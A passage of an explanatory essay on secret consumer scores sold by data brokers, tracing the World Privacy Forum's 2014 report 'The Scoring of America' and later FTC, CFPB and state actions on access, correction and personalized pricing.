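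The best recent view of such files comes from a Consumer Reports project that asked people to request their own. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026), a joint investigation with CalMatters and Consumer Reports, drew on more than 100 of these files and focused on Acxiom, which gave detailed answers. Across the files the reporters reviewed, Acxiom made predictions in more than 3,000 categories. It estimated people's alcohol use, body mass index and ability to pay their medical expenses, and scored from 1 to 100 how likely they were to be in the market for a Tesla Cybertruck. Dixon and Gellman's count of "hundreds" of scores now looks modest, although many of these categories are small variations on one question, such as which brands a person will buy.

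Tracey Reed, a nonprofit worker in Oregon, received 58 pages and said that much of the information was incorrect. Another person's file contained six different guesses at their age, according to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026). Volunteers requested the files, so the project can't provide an error rate either, but it shows that one of the largest brokers still sells data with obvious mistakes.

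A score can be wrong about most people and still be worth buying. If 1 percent of households respond to a random mailing and 1.5 percent respond when a score picks the addresses, the company gets 50 percent more customers for the same postage, even though the score was wrong about the other 98.5 percent. Buyers therefore put little pressure on brokers to be right about any particular person. Even Consumer Reports uses data from brokers, including Acxiom, to estimate who is likely to become a member, as it told The Markup.

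The files also listed more than 100 buyers, including the insurers GEICO and State Farm and the banks Citi, JPMorgan Chase and US Bank. Insurers and banks make eligibility decisions every day, so the list fits the critics' fear. But it doesn't show what each company did with the data, and all of them also do a lot of marketing.

### From scores to prices

Companies that estimate a customer's value may also try to estimate how much that customer will pay. *Secret Surveillance Scoring* (2019), a petition to the FTC, urged the agency to investigate companies that use hidden scores to treat customers differently, and argued that the practice divides Americans into "haves" and "have-nots".

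FTC staff published their first findings on the use of personal data in pricing in January 2025. They had studied documents from six companies that sell pricing tools or advice. Together, the companies had at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing shops. The tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in an online basket. In one of the staff's examples, a shop infers that a customer is a new parent and shows more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The price of each thermometer stays the same, but the customer is likely to spend more.

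That example was hypothetical, as were the others, so the findings show what the tools can do but not how often two people pay different prices for the same thing because of their data.

In a test published in December 2025 by Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries at the same shops on Instacart, a delivery service. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, with gaps of up to 23 percent. Instacart said it varied the prices at random and did not use personal data, and the groups found no evidence against this. The company stopped its price tests later that month.

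Companies can personalise prices more easily with discounts and offers than with surcharges, because customers resent paying a surcharge more than missing a coupon that someone else got. The Markup reports that a bank can use a data broker's profile to offer one person a better credit card sign-up bonus than another person. Data brokers also give people a "lifetime value score" and a "profit margin" label, much as Experian ranked households at the time of Dixon and Gellman's report.

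## The demand to open the scores, and what came of it

Dixon and Gellman wanted people to be able to see and correct scores like these for free. They argued that price matters because there are so many scores. Even if each score cost only a dollar, a family could spend hundreds of dollars to find out what companies had predicted about its members.

"The Scoring of America" also demanded that anyone who makes or uses a score publish its name, purpose, scale and every factor in it, and be able to show that it doesn't support unlawful discrimination. A company that uses a score against someone in a decision on a job, a loan, insurance or another significant opportunity should tell that person. The FTC should create a public registry of scores or make the industry create one. The report argued that government agencies should use only fully open scores, and only after public debate, because a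 government has no commercial secrets to protect.

### How much of a score to publish

*The Scoring of America* concedes that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some of their methods confidential. This is hard to reconcile with the demand to publish every factor, because choosing the factors is a large part of building a model. The introduction proposes a compromise in which a company discloses the elements of a score but not their weights.

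That compromise would not help most people much, because someone who reads a list of 1,000 factors without weights cannot tell which three or four matter. A list of the factors in a fraud score might also help a thief, even without the weights.

US credit law has a more useful compromise. People who get their credit score from a bureau also get the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. In a model that adds up weighted factors, one way to find them is to calculate, for each factor,

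b(x − r)

where b is the weight, x is the person's own value and r is the value for a typical good borrower. The factors with the most negative results hurt this person's score most. Each person learns what to check or change, and the company keeps most of the model private. The calculation is harder for a neural network, but approximate versions exist.

The demand for proof of non-discrimination has a different problem, because reasonable tests can conflict. Suppose 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another will fail to repay a loan. A perfectly accurate score would reject twice as large a share of the first group. It would pass a test that requires the same score to mean the same risk for everyone, but fail one that requires the lender to accept equal shares of both groups.

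Statisticians call the second test statistical parity. After an FTC workshop in September 2014, the World Privacy Forum's *WPF urges FTC to focus on providing statistical parity for consumers* used the term for something the group thought consumer protection lacked, and said the group had coined it. Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists had already used the term in a 2012 paper on fairness.

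### Is secret scoring illegal already?

Dixon and Gellman based the registry on the claim that secret scoring is inherently unfair and deceptive. That would make it illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act and let the FTC act without waiting for Congress.

Since 1994 the act has defined unfairness with a test of three parts. A practice is unfair only if:

1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
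2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury; and
3. benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Secret scores easily meet the second condition, because people can't avoid a score they have never heard of. The first is harder to meet because a person who gets a worse coupon loses very little, although the FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial. Whether a score meets the third depends on the score, and a good fraud score may benefit consumers far more than it harms them.

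Some secret scores are probably unfair, but secrecy alone doesn't make a score unfair. The one most likely to be unfair would be an identity score that repeatedly stops victims of identity theft from opening bank accounts and that they have no way to correct.

A deception charge fits secret scoring less well. In a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel on their drivers, the FTC decided that complete silence about the danger was not deceptive, but was unfair because the injuries were severe. By that reasoning, a broker does not deceive consumers by telling them nothing, but a shop does deceive its customers if it promises not to share their data and then sells it.

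The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) thought it uncertain whether the FTC's proposals on data brokers would have any real effect, because of a dispute over "actual" and "potential" harm. The FTC's *Big Data* (2016) took a narrower position than Dixon and Gellman's. It said that companies must not sell analytics to customers they know, or have reason to know, will use them to defraud or discriminate, and that each case would depend on its facts.

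A later case fits this narrower view. In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of unfairly using facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. Rite Aid had not told shoppers about the system, but the FTC objected mainly to the false matches and their consequences, such as staff searching people or ordering them to leave. The company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

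### The industry's case

The industry answered calls for new rules at the FTC's seminar on "alternative scoring products" on 19 March 2014, two weeks before *The Scoring of America* came out. Dixon sat on the panel with Stuart Pratt of the Consumer Data Industry Association and Rachel Thomas of the Direct Marketing Association.

The industry's best argument was that scores can bring people into the market. The FTC later gave the example of RiskView, a credit score from the data company LexisNexis. The score uses education, professional licences and property ownership as well as public records such as bankruptcies, so it can cover people who have hardly borrowed. A nurse who has never had a credit card might get a loan this way.

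But the example also supports the other side. LexisNexis sells RiskView as a product covered by the FCRA, so the people it scores can see their files and dispute mistakes. The company can evidently still sell the product with those rights in place.

Industry speakers also said that companies used the scores only for advertising, not to decide who qualified for a product, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. According to Ad Law Access' *FTC Highlights Alternative Scoring Products in Privacy Seminar* (2014), consumer advocates replied that people may assume the offers they see are the only ones available. Dixon partly agreed with the industry, saying that advertising concerned her less than using marketing data to decide eligibility, the FTC's *Alternative Scoring Products Tweets* (2014) reports.

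If the industry was right that nobody used marketing scores to decide eligibility, a law against doing so would have cost it very little.

Marketing representatives argued that existing law was enough, and pointed to the FTC's action against Spokeo, a website that sells profiles of people. Spokeo had paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle charges that it marketed its profiles to employers without following the FCRA. The case shows that regulators can use the law against a broker that advertises its data for hiring, but the law is less help against one that advertises the same data for marketing and doesn't ask how buyers use it.

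Hogan Lovells' *FTC Focuses on Alternative Scoring Products* also reports a warning that regulation could make scores less accurate. Banning a factor that predicts well would do that, but a right to correct mistakes should generally make scores more accurate. People do, however, have more reason to correct the mistakes that hurt them than the ones that help.

Ray Kingman, who ran the marketing data company Semcasting, responded to the World Privacy Forum's report with *In Defense Of Consumer Scores*. He described the scores as informed guesses about whether a product suits someone, and warned that without them every retailer would have to market to every customer the same way. This is a good argument against banning scores, but Dixon and Gellman did not propose a ban. Kingman also accepted that scores that could harm consumers should have rules, as credit scores do. Dixon's view is similar,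 though the two would surely disagree about how many scores that includes.

### Influence in Washington

The White House published a report on big data on 1 May 2014, four weeks after *The Scoring of America*. The World Privacy Forum's *Two WPF Reports Cited in White House Big Data Report* said the White House report "echoed closely" Dixon and Gellman's findings.

The White House's *Big Data* (2014) says that marketing scores can affect a person's chances of finding housing, or estimate their health, without being covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It cites *The Scoring of America* in a footnote to that sentence. Like *The Scoring of America*, the White House report calls for "practical ways of increasing consumer access to information about unregulated consumer scoring" and for ways to correct or suppress mistakes.

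Dixon and Gellman probably helped shape that passage, but it led to little. The White House's six main policy recommendations did not include a right to see one's scores. The review had begun in January and also drew on other work on the subject, such as a Senate staff report on data brokers and a book by the law professor Frank Pasquale.

The FTC had taken up the main ideas before *The Scoring of America* was published, so the report cannot have been their source at the agency. In 2012 the FTC recommended that data brokers give people reasonable access to their data, and in December of that year it ordered nine brokers to hand over information for a study. In its call for comments on the March 2014 seminar, it asked whether people should have access to their scores and whether the FCRA should cover some of them.

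Dixon may have influenced the agency earlier, since she had been making the same arguments in public. In her Senate testimony of December 2013, she called for a wider definition of eligibility that would include identity checks, fraud checks and background checks by dating sites and clubs. She also described "modeled" credit scores, which she said brokers built entirely from non-credit data to avoid giving people their rights under the FCRA.

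The study of nine brokers ended on 27 May 2014 with a report, *Data Brokers: A Call for Transparency and Accountability*, in which the FTC (2014) asked Congress for a law. In a statement published by the FTC (2014), Commissioner Julie Brill wrote that the proposals would let people see and correct data used in marketing and in "risk mitigation" products, which include identity and fraud checks. She also wanted Congress to make brokers take reasonable steps to stop clients from using their products illegally.

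Some privacy advocates found the proposals too weak. EPIC's *FTC Report on Data Brokers Fails to Address Consumer Privacy Concerns* (2014) criticized the FTC for not addressing scoring. The agency had also suggested a central website where people could opt out of about 50 of the largest brokers. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC’s Data Broker Report Brings New Facts to Light* (2014) argued that the site should include every broker that substantially affects consumers, because a limit based on size would tempt companies to stay below it.

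Congress did not pass the law. A separate bill to regulate data brokers, which Senators Rockefeller and Markey introduced before *The Scoring of America* came out, also failed.

The FTC's 2016 report drew on the record of the March 2014 seminar. It cited a comment that Dixon and Gellman had submitted in August 2014, but only on the large amounts of data that predictive models can need. WilmerHale's *FTC Report Examines Legal and Policy Considerations for Big Data Analytics* noted that the report proposed no new law.

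People in the field continued to read and cite *The Scoring of America*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers 2014* listed it among the year's best work on privacy, and the record of a 2019 U.S. Senate hearing on data brokers mentions it. These references show that it gave policymakers a useful description of the problem, but its effect on any particular law is harder to establish.

### Would openness make scoring fairer?

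Several scholars were working on the same problem when Dixon and Gellman wrote, and not all of them thought disclosure was the best remedy.

In *The Scored Society* (2014), Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale proposed a form of due process for scores. People would get notice of a score that affected them and a chance to challenge it, and the FTC could inspect a scoring system's data and code and test the system. For instance, an examiner could enter two imaginary applicants who differ only in their ZIP code and compare their scores. This largely avoids the conflict over trade secrets, because the company has to show its methods only to the regulator. The proposal also depends on the regulator having enough skilled staff and being willing to use them.

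In Upturn's *Knowing the Score* (2014), David Robinson and Harlan Yu were more hopeful about some new kinds of data. They found that records of regular bill payments could help people whose credit files contain little information, but they considered the value and fairness of more unusual data unproven. They also found that companies were altering credit data and selling it for unregulated marketing, which supports one of Dixon and Gellman's main complaints.

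Schmitz (2014), a law professor, feared that scores would send the best deals and remedies to customers who were already wealthy and well informed. Letting customers see their own scores would only partly solve this. A customer who waits 45 minutes on the phone might learn that she has a low score, but she would also need to know how long other customers wait.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a broader objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argued that people who can see inside a system may still not understand it, or may understand it but have no power to change it. A company can also bury the important facts in detail, and a system may change before anyone finishes examining it.

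Consumer scores illustrate most of these points. Someone who receives a 400-page file may miss the one entry that matters. A list of factors would not have exposed the problem with the health score that predicted cost instead of sickness, but researchers with much fuller access found it. Ananny and Crawford's argument is therefore stronger against relying on public disclosure than against disclosure in general. Individuals are best placed to spot errors in their own records, but finding a bias across thousands of people takes an auditor with data on all of them.

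### What the law now requires

The states have done more than the federal government. In 2017 the World Privacy Forum's report was filed with a committee of the Vermont House, and in 2018 Vermont passed the first US law requiring data brokers to register with the state each year. Legislators had the report available, but state officials were also running their own study of data brokers in 2017. The law created a public list of companies, not the list of scores that Dixon and Gellman had asked for. California, Texas and Oregon later set up their own broker registries.

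The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the main rules under the FCRA, made the most ambitious federal attempt. In December 2024 it proposed that a company selling data on people's income, credit history, credit scores or debt payments would generally count as a consumer reporting agency, whatever the buyer did with the data. This would have closed much of the gap that Dixon and Gellman described by preventing brokers from avoiding the law by calling such data a marketing product. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, after a change of administration, saying it was no longer necessary or appropriate.

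California's rules on access come closest to the middle ground in *The Scoring of America*. The state's privacy law counts inferences about a person as personal information. In 2022 its attorney general concluded that a company must generally disclose those inferences on request, even if it made them itself, but does not have to reveal the trade secrets behind them, such as a formula.

California has also made it easier to have data deleted. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one request through a state website to every registered broker, instead of contacting hundreds of companies. The law required brokers to start processing the requests that August. But it exempts some data, including data covered by the FCRA, and people who delete their data this way don't find out what their scores were.

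Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, goes furthest on correction. When a company uses automated profiling in an important decision, such as one about a loan, housing or a job, the person affected can ask for the reason and review the data. If the data was wrong, the person can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. California will require notice and an explanation for many such decisions from January 2027, but its rule excludes advertising, where many consumer scores are used.

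Since November 2025, New York has generally required shops that set prices using a customer's data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The notice doesn't show which data the shop used or whether somebody else paid less.

The demand for proof of non-discrimination now has less federal support. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral disadvantages one group without good reason. A consumer score is more likely to discriminate in this way than by using race openly. Some states still enforce such rules under their own laws.

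### What happens when people ask

A right to see a score is useful only if companies answer requests. For *Consumer Beware!* (2025), Elina van Kempen and colleagues sent access requests to all 543 data brokers on California's registry. More than 40 percent never responded. Some of the others asked for personal details they did not already hold, so a person had to give a broker more information to find out what it knew.

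Even if every broker complied, few people would request their data from all 543. At ten minutes per request, that would take about 90 hours. California's website lets people ask all the brokers at once to delete their data, but people who want to see their data must still ask each broker separately.

Still, the Acxiom files that volunteers obtained for Consumer Reports in 2026 were detailed enough for people to spot mistakes. In that sense, the access that Dixon and Gellman asked for works, at least for patient applicants dealing with a large broker.

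Correcting a mistake is still harder than finding one. Under the FCRA, people who correct a credit report can ask the bureau to notify companies that recently received the old version. People who correct a marketing file usually have no similar right, so companies that already bought the data may keep using the wrong information.
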